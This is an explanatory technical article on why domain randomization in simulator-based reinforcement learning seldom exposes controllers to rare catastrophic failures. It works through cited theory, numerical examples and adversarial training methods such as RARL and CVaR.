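# Why domain randomization misses rare catastrophes in reinforcement learning, and what adversarial training does about it

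## Background on randomized training, rare catastrophes and learned adversaries

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. Engineers use it to train controllers for walking robots, robot arms, drones and simulated cars, usually in a physics simulator, where crashes do no damage. No simulator matches the world exactly, so a controller that works in one may fail outside it. A popular remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers randomly vary properties such as friction, weight or delay between training attempts so that the controller cannot rely on a single version of the physics. It is less clear whether this variation prepares a controller for rare but severe failures, such as a car crash or a humanoid's fall. Adversarial training instead trains a second program to cause those failures.

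### Learning in a simulator

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. Their task illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* describes the current situation, here with 52 numbers for the positions and motions of the arm and the puck. An *action* is what the arm does next, here specified by seven target joint angles. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, nowadays almost always a neural network. The *reward* is a number given after each action, in this task 0 if the puck is within 7 centimetres of its target and −1 otherwise. An *episode* is one complete attempt, which lasts about four seconds here. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards discounted. Training adjusts the network to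 increase the average return.

The puck task took about 100 million steps of practice. A cluster of 100 processor cores simulated them in eight hours, while a real arm running at 25 steps a second would have needed 46 days of nonstop practice. Simulation is also safer, because a learner has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on real hardware some of those actions break the robot or hurt a bystander.

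Training in a simulator is faster and safer than training on a real robot, but the simulator is never an exact match for reality. Roboticists call the mismatch the reality gap. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) lists some of its causes, including parts that bend, slack between gear teeth, wear, and the behaviour of fluids. Careful calibration narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Worse, a policy trained in one simulator tends to overfit, so that its success depends on quirks of that simulator. When Peng and colleagues tested policies on a real robot arm, one trained under a single fixed setting of the physics failed in all 10 trials. After training under randomized physics, the same kind of network succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with memory succeeded in 89% of 28. Only the difference between 0% and 67% isolates the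 effect of randomization, because the best policy also had memory. The exact percentages mean little with so few trials, but it is hard to doubt that randomization helped.

### Domain randomization

The method needs a simulator with adjustable parameters, which Peng and colleagues write together as $\mu$, and a probability distribution $\rho_\mu$ over their values. At the start of each episode the computer draws a fresh $\mu$, the policy plays the episode under those physics, and the learning algorithm updates the policy from the result. Over many episodes this maximizes

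$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho_\mu}\big[V_\mu(\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $V_\mu(\pi)$ is its average return in the simulator with parameters $\mu$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over draws of $\mu$. The average inside $V_\mu(\pi)$ runs over the chance events within one version of the physics; the outer one runs over the versions. Both are plain averages, and a bad result in one simulator counts only in proportion to how often that simulator comes up.

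Memory matters because the policy is not told which $\mu$ it faces. A policy that remembers its last few actions and their effects can infer whether the puck is heavy or the table slippery, and adjust. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the ideal product of domain randomization as the policy with the best average return over the set of simulators, among all policies that may use the history of the episode.

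In practice, the distribution is a list of ranges. *KiRAS* (Wei, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the following ranges for Solo-8, a four-legged robot that weighs about 2 kilograms.

| Parameter | Randomization range |
|---|---|
| Change in body mass | −0.5 to +0.25 kg |
| Shift of the body's centre of mass, per axis | −0.02 to +0.05 m |
| Friction coefficient at the contacts | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Change of speed from a push, every 5 seconds | −0.1 to +0.1 m/s |
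| Delay between command and movement | 0 to 15 ms |
| Stiffness setting of the joint controller | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal |
| Damping setting of the joint controller | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal |

People chose every number in that table, and their ranges exclude a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 or a push of 0.5 m/s. Designers choose different ranges for other robots. For Boston Dynamics' two Atlas humanoids, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, allowed pushes of up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction and varied the torso's mass by up to 8 kg either way. Their friction range also excludes ice, with minimum coefficients of 0.6 for static friction and 0.5 for sliding friction.

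Domain randomization grew out of work on images. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, flew a real quadrotor through corridors using a policy trained only on rendered corridors with random textures, lighting and furniture. A few months later, Tobin and colleagues tested the idea under the name domain randomization. They trained an object detector, rather than a reinforcement-learning policy, on deliberately unrealistic pictures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They also proposed the method's founding hypothesis, that with enough variety in the simulator the real world may look like one more variation. Peng and colleagues then extended the method from appearance to physics, as a few earlier groups had begun to do, and randomized 95 parameters at once.

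According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, OpenAI then used randomization to train a robot hand to turn objects between its fingers. It later trained a hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, widening the randomization ranges as the policy improved. In 2018, a group working on a four-legged robot found that randomizing the physics was not enough to transfer its gaits to the hardware, and it had to improve its model of the motors first. Randomization is still in everyday use, and Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it a "cornerstone technique" in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, even as they propose to go past it. He and Xu report that setting the ranges is still largely trial and error, although language models can now generate ranges that perform as well as an expert's.

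### Catastrophes, failure rates and adversaries

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) defines a *catastrophe* as an event that brings an extremely negative reward and should not happen under a reasonable policy, such as a collision with another car. By this definition, a robot that loses a little speed on gravel has not suffered a catastrophe, because the loss is small. Neither has a robot that falls when the floor collapses, because that could happen under a reasonable policy.

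To say how reliable a policy is, one also needs a *failure rate*. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, score each episode 1 if it ends in catastrophe and 0 if it does not, and define the failure probability as

$$p=\mathbb{E}[c(X,Z)]$$

Here $c$ is the score, $X$ is the starting conditions, drawn from a stated distribution, and $Z$ is all other randomness in the episode. A failure rate is close to meaningless without that distribution, because a car fails at different rates on dry motorways and icy lanes. Even a very small failure rate can decide whether a policy is worth using. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that fails more than once per 100 million miles would then do more harm than good, and the company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably sure that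 its car doesn't fail that often.

A *disturbance* is anything that makes the task harder for the policy: a force, an altered action or observation, or a changed parameter. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) borrowed the idea from control theory that simulator errors can count as disturbances. For instance, unexpectedly high friction acts like an extra force at the point of contact, opposing the motion. A policy that withstands every such force should therefore also cope with the errors. There are too many possible forces to try them all, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second agent, the *adversary*, to find the harmful ones. The agent being trained to withstand them is the *protagonist*. The adversary receives the negative of the protagonist's reward, and the two take turns learning, each against a frozen copy of the other.

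The designer still has to fix a *disturbance set*, which defines what the adversary may do and how strongly it may act. An adversary with no strength leaves training unchanged, while one with unlimited strength can stop the protagonist from ever succeeding, so there is nothing to learn. The designer therefore has to choose a limit in between, much as domain randomization requires choosing a range.

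### Three meanings of coverage

*Coverage* is how much of the space of possible failures training or testing reaches, with each failure weighted by its likelihood when the statistic requires it. People who say that randomized training "covers" a failure may mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement about the method comes from confusing them.

They may mean that the failure can occur in training at all. Chen and colleagues assume this when they suppose that the real world is one of the simulators in the set. Dai and colleagues allow that real physics may lie outside the randomized family. They tested a two-legged robot in conditions they chose as extreme, with an oiled surface and loads of up to 80% of the robot's weight. If the simulator cannot produce a failure, more practice in it will not directly help, though a policy may cope by luck or because the situation resembles one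 it has met.

They may mean that the failure occurs often enough to learn from. Sadeghi and Levine pointed out that a vehicle must experience at least some collisions in training to learn to avoid them. Wide ranges do not guarantee that failures will occur often enough. If Solo-8 fell only when friction was in the lowest twentieth of its range, the load in the heaviest twentieth and the delay in the longest twentieth, and the draws were uniform and independent, one episode in 8,000 would meet all three conditions. If a fall also required stiffness and damping each to be in an extreme twentieth, the figure would be one in 3.2 million. The policy would hardly ever practise that combination, even though every setting is within the ranges in the table. Uesato and colleagues found the same scarcity with a simulated humanoid. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes,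 so another 300,000 would yield about three falls. They judged that far too few to train a network that predicts failures.

Practising a failure in simulation does not ensure that a policy learns to avoid it. Sadeghi and Levine's quadrotor had plenty of simulated collisions to learn from and still hit things in real buildings, though the difference between rendered and real corridors may explain this as much as poor learning does. Training that maximizes average reward can also preserve a failure. If hurrying earns one extra point per episode but causes a fall that loses 500 points once in a thousand episodes, hurrying still gains half a point on average. A policy can also become too cautious. Dai and colleagues warn that a policy trained across very wide ranges may give up speed or precision everywhere to stay upright in conditions it will seldom meet.

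### The claim, and what could test it

Pan and colleagues claimed in 2019 that training on randomized environments protects an agent against common situations but not rare catastrophes. They also claimed that an adversary that seeks out catastrophes can provide the missing experience, so a protagonist trained against it crashes less often.

Their main complaint was that random changes are highly unlikely to produce a catastrophe. They made the same complaint about adversaries like that of Pinto and colleagues, which are trained only to lower the total reward, and added a term that draws the adversary toward risky situations. Either kind of adversary can make a rare failure common in training, but only if the failure lies within its disturbance set, so what is possible in training depends on the designer as much as it does with randomization. The accompanying driving experiment used a single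 racing simulator, which is too narrow a base for a general statement about either method.

Theorems offer the most general evidence because they hold for every task that meets their assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that the real world belongs to the set of simulators and that the simulators relate to one another in certain ways. They proved that, under these conditions, the return that a policy trained with domain randomization loses in the real world grows more slowly than the length of the episode. However, the result concerns only return, and a policy that loses little return can still cause an occasional disaster.

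Simulation experiments can compare the two methods under equal conditions thousands of times. Experimenters need to measure crashes as well as average return, because the average can rise while crashes stay just as frequent. The choice of test also matters. A protagonist trained against an adversary should do well against a similar one, but that alone does not show that it will do well on a wet road. Searches for failures in trained policies come closer to measuring the risk of catastrophe, since they can find catastrophes that random testing misses and sometimes estimate how likely they are. Work on language-model agents, where the disturbance is text instead of a force, helps test whether the claim about adversarial training holds outside physical tasks.

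Trials on real machines include everything the simulator leaves out, but they are small. Even if Peng and colleagues' best policy had succeeded in all 28 of its trials, a true failure rate of 10% would still have been consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. Road vehicles drive far enough to record rare crashes, but those records reflect the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and hand-written rules, so researchers can seldom attribute the results to one training method. Replication is also scarce. In He and Xu's assessment of the evidence for 185 published claims of transfer in robot learning, most claims came with a comparison that isolated the thing transferred, but only 15 of those comparisons also reported how much results varied. They found no independent replication that met their definition.

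## What theory says about randomization and rare failures

Domain randomization can miss a rare failure for five reasons. The failure may lie outside the randomization range. It may be inside the range but come up too rarely. It may require several disturbances in a particular order, which random sampling hardly ever produces. The policy may encounter the failure in training but keep risking it because the average return outweighs the loss. Or the behaviour that avoids the failure in one environment may do badly in the others. Longer training helps when the failure comes up too rarely, but it doesn't widen the randomization range or change the training objective.

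### Failures outside the range

Solo-8's friction range leaves out very slippery floors, and more training won't add them. A wider range would include them, but this works only for properties that the simulator models. If the simulated robot has rigid feet, no choice of ranges will produce a fall that starts with a bending foot.

One might hope that a simulator very close to reality would be good enough. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give a counterexample. They attach a cost as well as a reward to each state, and they call a policy safe if its expected total cost, with later costs discounted, stays within a fixed budget. In the example, the agent makes a single choice between two actions. It then stays forever either in a state that pays 1 and costs 1 at every step, or in a state that pays and costs nothing. The actions differ only in how often they lead to the costly state:

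| | Chance of the costly state in every simulator | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | ½ + ε | ½ + 2ε |
| Action 2 | ½ | ½ + ε |

The budget equals the cost of reaching the costly state with probability ½ + ε. In the simulators, both actions stay within the budget and action 1 earns more reward, so training picks action 1. In reality, action 1 exceeds the budget and only action 2 is safe. With ε at 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the budget is 50.49 and the real cost of action 1 is 51.48. The same happens however small ε is.

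All the simulators in this example are identical, so reweighting them would change nothing. The problem is that reality differs slightly from all of them. The costly state comes up about half the time and the overrun is only 2%, so the example doesn't show a rare failure, but it is easy to adapt. If a crash has probability zero in every simulator and one in 10,000 in reality, the simulators are still very close to reality, but no simulated episode ever contains the crash.

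As and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse reality can be:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[C_{\mu}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[D_{\mu}(\pi)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the policy's average cost across the randomized simulators. $D_\mu(\pi)$ is the simulator's average error in predicting the next state, over the situations the policy encounters. $L$ measures how sharply future cost can change between neighbouring states, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so a small error at each step can add up to a large error in cost.

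Their method, SPiDR, adds an estimate of the prediction error to the cost during training, which pushes the policy away from situations where the simulator is unreliable. If the added penalty is at least as large as the true error, a policy that meets the budget in training also meets it in reality. Measuring the true error requires data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from the spread of next states that several randomized simulators predict. This works when reality lies near the simulated family. If every simulator predicts the same wrong next state, the spread and the penalty are both zero. As and colleagues exclude that case by assumption, but the missing ice and the rigid foot are examples of it.

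The method kept two real robots within their cost budget where plain randomization did not, but its guarantee concerns expected discounted cost, which can be small even when crashes are common. Suppose a crash incurs a one-time cost of 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted cost, so a budget of 0.001 would permit a crash at that step in about 15% of episodes.

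### Failures that seldom come up

Let $p$ be the chance that a random episode contains the conditions for a particular failure. If the draws are independent, the chance that these conditions never appear in $N$ episodes is

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}.$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, the chance of never meeting the conditions in 10,000 episodes is about 37%. It takes roughly $3/p$ episodes, or 30,000 here, to have a 95% chance of meeting them at least once. Training on Peng and colleagues' puck task took around a million episodes of about 100 steps each. A condition that occurs in one in a million episodes would have had a 37% chance of never appearing during that training, and one that occurs in one in 100 million would have had a 99% chance.

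One encounter with a failure is also far from enough to teach a policy to avoid it. The learning algorithm changes the network slightly after each batch of episodes, and a single crash affects only one of many thousands of these changes. If the policy needs 100 examples of the failure, it must train for about $100/p$ episodes.

The formula fits randomly drawn conditions, such as ice, better than it fits failures, because how often a failure occurs depends on the policy. Early in training, a policy falls constantly on ordinary floors, and some of what it learns from those falls may carry over to unusual floors. As it improves, it falls less often and gets less practice with each kind of fall that remains.

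The designer can raise $p$ by drawing extreme values more often. In the previous section's hypothetical example, Solo-8 fell only when friction, load and delay were each in an extreme twentieth of their ranges, which happens once in 8,000 episodes. If half of the draws for each of these parameters came from that extreme twentieth, the combination would come up once in eight episodes. However, the designer would have to know which combination to favour. Solo-8 has seven randomized parameters in the earlier table, and if each can be extreme at either end, there are 128 ways for all seven to be extreme together. Practising these combinations also leaves fewer episodes for ordinary walking.

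### Failures that need coordinated disturbances

Suppose that at each of ten moments the computer pushes a robot left, right or not at all, with equal probability, and that the robot falls only if all ten pushes go right. The chance of this is $(1/3)^{10}$, or one in 59,049. If the fall required twenty pushes to the right, the chance would be one in about 3.5 billion. The failure is more likely in a longer episode because the run of pushes can start at any point. With 100 pushes in an episode, ten rightward pushes in a row occur about once in 970 episodes. But each additional push that the failure requires still makes it about three times rarer.

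Random pushes also tend to cancel. Ten random pushes typically produce a net push of about 2.6 units left or right, while ten rightward pushes add up to 10. A designer who checks only that each push is at full strength may therefore greatly overestimate how harsh the training is.

The answer depends heavily on how the computer draws the pushes. If it picks one direction at the start of each episode and keeps it, like a steady wind, the ten rightward pushes happen in a third of all episodes, and the policy gets plenty of practice against them. But a robot may also fall when pushes alternate in time with its own swaying, which a simulator with only steady winds can never produce. Drawing each push independently makes every pattern possible but each long one very rare. The computer can instead draw whole patterns, which makes a few of them common, but somebody has to think of those in advance.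 An adversary is appealing largely because it could find a harmful sequence itself, one push at a time.

### Failures that the average outweighs

Consider two policies for the same simulated car. The cautious one returns 90 in every episode. The fast one returns 100, except in one episode in 10,000, when it crashes on a patch of ice that the computer places at random. If a crash returns −1,000, the fast policy averages

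$$0.9999\times 100+0.0001\times(-1{,}000)=99.89$$

and wins easily. If a crash returns −1,000,000, it averages −0.01 and loses. The break-even point is a crash return of −99,900.

Those are true averages, which a learner can only estimate from a sample. The next table shows what 10,000 episodes of the fast policy may look like.

| Crashes in 10,000 episodes | Probability | Sample average if a crash returns −1,000 | Sample average if a crash returns −1,000,000 |
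|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 99.89 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 99.78 | −100.02 |
| 3 or more | 0.08 | 99.67 or less | −200.03 or less |

When a crash returns −1,000, the fast policy has the higher average return, so even a perfect learner with unlimited episodes would choose it. That is the right decision if −1,000 accurately reflects how bad a crash is. If the designer considers one crash in 10,000 episodes unacceptable, the objective is wrong.

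When a crash returns −1,000,000, the objective correctly ranks the cautious policy higher, but the sample may be too small. With probability 0.37, the sample contains no crash. The fast policy then appears to earn exactly 100, and the learner picks it even though it is much worse. More episodes would correct this, as would a simulator that produces ice more often.

A designer can fix the objective by raising the penalty beyond the break-even point, by capping the failure rate separately, or by maximizing something other than the plain average. One alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst 1% of episodes, the fast policy with a crash return of −1,000 averages 89, so the cautious policy scores higher. Over the worst 5%, the fast policy averages 97.8 and again scores higher. Choosing the fraction, like choosing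 the penalty, is therefore a judgement about risk. None of these fixes works if the training sample contains no crashes.

Maximizing average return can also mean neglecting an entire environment. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which one action earns a reward of ½ per step in every simulator. A second action earns 1 in one simulator and less than ¼ in all the others. With 405 simulators and episodes of 100 steps, trying the second action even once loses more than ¼ in each of 404 simulators, or over 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries the second action, and if the exceptional simulator matches reality, it forgoes half of the available return. This is a missed gain rather than a crash, but it shows that even an ideal learner with unlimited data can give up reward in a rare environment to raise its average.

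### Why rare events make learning noisy

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, analysed the sampling problem for a learner that estimates the value of a fixed policy, meaning its average return from each state. Their examples of rare events include a failed link in a computer network and a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. At each step the event happens with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise the system behaves normally:

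$$p(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,f(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon\,g(s'\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state, while $f$ describes normal operation and $g$ the event. The standard method, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate of each state's value. After every step it moves that estimate a little toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. The estimates settle toward the values of a world without events until an event happens, and then they jump. Only about $\varepsilon N$ of $N$ observed steps carry any information about the events, so nearly all of the error comes from the events.

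For the fast policy, when a crash returns −1,000,000, the return of a single episode has a standard deviation of about 10,000. After 10,000 episodes, the standard error of the average is still 100, which is more than the difference of 90 between the two policies. Reducing it to 10 takes a million episodes.

Frank and colleagues proposed importance sampling, which here means making rare events more common in the simulator and correcting for the change afterwards. If the simulator triggers the event with probability $\hat\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, the learner multiplies samples with the event by $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ and all other samples by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$. These weights correct the average for the changed probability. Their algorithm also adjusts $\hat\varepsilon$ during learning so that the events' share of the samples is proportional to their contribution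 to the value.

This rule applies to the fast policy if we treat each episode as one step. Crashes contribute −100 to the policy's average return and ordinary episodes contribute 99.99, so crashes should make up about half of the sample. Each crash then gets a weight of 0.0002, and the standard error after 10,000 episodes falls from 100 to 2. If a crash returned −1,000, crashes would contribute only −0.1 to the average and should make up about one episode in a thousand.

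Frank and colleagues proved that the resulting estimates converge to the correct values, but their assumptions are demanding. The designer has to know the true probability of the event and be able to trigger it at will. The event must also be independent of what the agent does, which is reasonable for a gust of wind but not for a collision during overtaking. The algorithm evaluates a policy rather than improving it. It suits a designer who already knows that ice is dangerous and wants to practise on it without distorting the average, but it does not help to discover unknown dangers.

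Rare failures can be easier to predict than the number of complete failures suggests. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) proves that a least-squares version of temporal-difference learning can reach a given relative accuracy far more efficiently than averaging over complete runs. The proof covers systems with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current one. Temporal-difference learning can combine parts of different runs, such as one in which a robot stumbles and another in which a stumble turns into a fall, but each part must appear in at least one run.

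### One policy for many environments

Sometimes no single policy can do well in every simulator. In another construction by Chen and colleagues, the agent's first move is a choice among $M$ actions. In each of the $M$ simulators, a different action leads to a permanent reward, and all the others lead to an inescapable state with no reward. Because the agent has no information about which simulator it is in, it succeeds in only one of the $M$ simulators on average, even after unlimited training. A car that must choose a lane before it can see which one is blocked faces the same problem.

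As in the puck task, memory lets a policy identify which simulator it is in, provided it can do so before anything irreversible happens. A policy without memory can't use an earlier wheel slip to guide its decisions unless the slip still shows in the current state, so it has to drive the same way on ice and dry asphalt.

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee. They first imagine a policy that compares its experience with all the candidate simulators, discards those that do not fit, and acts well in the ones that remain. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ in any simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator. Domain randomization maximizes the average over $M$ equally likely simulators, so its losses, added up over all of them, cannot exceed $MC$. In the worst case, that entire sum falls on the simulator that matches reality. The loss in the real world is therefore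 at most $MC$. For a finite set of simulators, the full calculation gives

$$\text{loss}=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $O$ hides a constant factor, and $D$ limits how long it takes on average to get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. The loss per step shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt H$, so a policy that has time to learn about its surroundings ends up doing nearly as well as one that knew them from the start. If the simulators are clearly different from one another, the total loss grows even more slowly, as a power of $\log H$. Without memory it can grow in proportion to $H$. Chen and colleagues also proved that in the worst case every policy loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, so there is limited room for a better guarantee.

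Three of the theorem's assumptions matter a great deal for rare failures. First, the real world belongs to the set of simulators. Second, training finds the policy with the best possible average, so the theorem doesn't address whether a million episodes contain enough ice. Third, the agent can always get from any state to any other in reasonable time. A robot that can stand up after a fall meets this third assumption, but a wrecked car does not. The result depends on it, because the construction with no way out shows that the loss can otherwise be as large as the whole episode.

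For continuous ranges, such as friction from 0.5 to 1.25, the factor $M$ becomes one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. The guarantee also requires returns to vary smoothly among simulators near reality. The factor is modest if real conditions are typical of training, but it is 10,000 if training draws conditions like them once in 10,000 episodes. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the unusual conditions where a rare failure is likely to happen.

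Data from the real system can reduce this factor. In *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study a method that finds the distribution of simulator parameters that makes a set of recorded real movements most probable, then trains on draws from it. They prove that with enough data the distribution converges to the true parameters, provided that the true system belongs to the simulated family and the data are sufficient to distinguish the candidates. Uniform randomization gives the simulator that matches the real system a weight of $1/M$. The fitted distribution eventually gives it a weight of at least some fixed $\alpha$, so the worst possible loss drops from $MC$ to $C/\alpha$. With 100 simulators and a weight of one half, the loss drops from $100C$ to $2C$. The $M^3$ in the formula above also becomes $M$.

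In practice, the fitted distribution can become too narrow while still centred on the wrong values. Fickinger and colleagues add a bonus for keeping it wide. On a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, the bonus reduced the estimation error from 6.19 to 1.44 with 20 recorded runs, and from 3.35 to 2.28 with 40. The error with the bonus was larger with 40 runs than with 20, so these single fits are probably noisy.

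Fitting the distribution to data can reduce coverage of rare failures. The theorem does not address this drawback because it assumes that the real system has one fixed set of parameters, whereas real conditions change. If a road is icy on one day in a thousand, a month of records has a 97% chance of containing no ice. A distribution fitted to those records will concentrate on dry asphalt. This would improve the policy's average return, but the policy would practise on ice even less than under broad uniform ranges.

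### From average return to failure rate

The limits on lost return do not limit how often a policy fails. With a crash return of −1,000, the fast policy is the better of the two available, so its loss is zero, but it still crashes once in 10,000 episodes.

The limits on loss also don't become tight enough in long episodes to rule out crashes indirectly. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always recover within about $D$ steps, so a crash lowers the total reward by at most about $D$. Even with the other factors and the hidden constant set to 1, the limit of $D\sqrt H$ is about $32D$ for an episode of 1,000 steps, so a policy could crash and recover about 32 times in every episode without exceeding it.

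Fickinger and colleagues come closest to a statement about failure rates with a lemma about simulators that do not match reality. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the simulator and reality in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the average return of any policy differs between the two by at most $H^2\Delta$. With a reward of 1 at the moment of a crash and 0 at all other times, the average return is the failure rate, so the real failure rate is at most $H^2\Delta$ higher than the one in the simulator.

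With 1,000 steps, $H^2$ is a million, so keeping the difference below one in a million requires a $\Delta$ of one in a trillion. If the simulator and the real system are both deterministic, any difference between them in the robot's next position makes $\Delta$ equal to 1, and the lemma then allows any failure rate from 0 to 1.

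## What theory promises from training against an adversary

Random pushes rarely line up ten times in a row, but an adversary rewarded for making the robot fall can learn to line them up in every episode. Adversarial training optimizes the protagonist's return under the worst condition the adversary can find, rather than its average return over random conditions. Ideally, this guarantees the protagonist a minimum return under every disturbance in the disturbance set. The guarantee holds only if the set contains the real danger and the adversary finds the worst disturbance in it. The proofs that training produces such an adversary cover much simpler systems than a neural network controlling a robot.

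### Simulator errors as forces

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), Pinto and colleagues' method, treats errors in the simulator as extra forces. Suppose a simulated robot weighs 5 kg and the real one weighs 6 kg. For horizontal motion, the real robot obeys $F=6a$, or $F-a=5a$. It therefore moves as the simulated robot would if an extra force opposed its acceleration with 1 newton for every m/s². If the robot never accelerates faster than 2 m/s², an adversary that can push with 2 newtons can reproduce the effect of the missing kilogram.

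This force holds the robot back when it speeds up and pushes it onward when it brakes. Independent random pushes don't depend on what the robot is doing, which is why Morimoto and Doya's conference paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (journal version 2005) warned against treating simulator errors as ordinary random noise.

RARL sets up a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At every step both agents observe the state, the protagonist chooses an action and the adversary chooses a force. The simulator computes the next state and the protagonist's reward $r$, and the adversary receives $-r$. If $R(\pi,\nu)$ is the average return when the protagonist follows policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows policy $\nu$, the minimax objective is

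$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;R(\pi,\nu).$$

Training alternates between the two agents:

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both agents act, and use the rewards to update the protagonist. Repeat this for a fixed number of updates.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Run new episodes and use the negated rewards to update the adversary, again for a fixed number of updates.
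4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the policies settle or the planned number of rounds is over.

Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can make these updates, because a frozen opponent is part of the environment. The designer decides where the adversary's forces act. For a simulated two-legged walker, Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push both feet. They also suggest giving it powers the protagonist lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction.

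### Origins in control theory

The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that limits how much any disturbance can upset a system. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$ and $z_t$ the error that the engineer wants to keep small. The worst-case gain $G$ satisfies

$$G^2=\sup_{w\neq 0}\frac{\sum_t \lVert z_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert w_t\rVert^2}.$$

If the gain is 2, a disturbance whose squared values sum to 1 can cause errors whose squared values sum to at most 4. The small gain theorem guarantees that a system with a gain of at most $g$ remains stable under any stable modelling error with a gain below $1/g$, so lowering the system's gain extends the guarantee to larger errors in the simulator.

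Keeping the gain below $g$ means keeping $\sum_t(\lVert z_t\rVert^2-g^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2)$ at or below zero whatever the disturbance. This is already a game in which the controller tries to make the sum small and a disturber tries to make it large. The $g^2$ term penalizes the disturber for larger disturbances. Morimoto and Doya turned the game into reinforcement learning by adding that term to the reward and training a disturber alongside the controller. On a simplified, linear pendulum, the learned controller nearly matched the exact H-infinity solution. They noted that no suitable policy exists if the designer sets $g$ too low.

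RARL caps the force the adversary can apply instead of penalizing its effort. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) connects ordinary control of linear systems, where the disturbance is random noise, with the H-infinity problem, where an adversary of limited power replaces the noise. A designer can also include both noise and an adversary.

### CVaR as a game against a limited adversary

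A full minimax adversary ignores how likely a disturbance is. CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, takes likelihood into account, and it also has an adversary hidden in it. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, build on the following identity, written here for a return $Z$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1.$$

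The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor $\xi$. No factor may exceed $1/\alpha$, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. The adversary does best by raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes as far as it can and reducing those of the best outcomes to zero.

In the earlier two-policy example, with a crash return of −1,000, the fast policy scores as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Largest factor | Crash probability after the change | Score of the fast policy |
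|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.0001 | 99.89 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.002 | 97.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01 | 89 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | −10 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | −1,000 |

The cautious policy scores 90 in every row, so it has the higher score once $\alpha$ falls below about 1.1%. In the last row, the adversary can make the crash certain, and CVaR gives the same result as a full minimax adversary.

This adversary can only raise the probability of events the simulator already produces. If a crash has probability zero, multiplying that by 10,000 still gives zero. A force adversary is more powerful in this respect because it can apply pushes that random training would never include.

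Chow and colleagues proved that the same identity holds over a whole episode if the adversary has a budget. At each step, the adversary may multiply the probabilities of the next states, but the product of its factors along any possible course of the episode may not exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1%, it could multiply a probability by 100 once or by 10 twice. In the earlier example, the robot falls after ten random pushes to the right, which happens once in 59,049 attempts. An adversary with a budget of 100 can raise that probability to at most about one in 590, while a force adversary without a budget can cause the fall every time.

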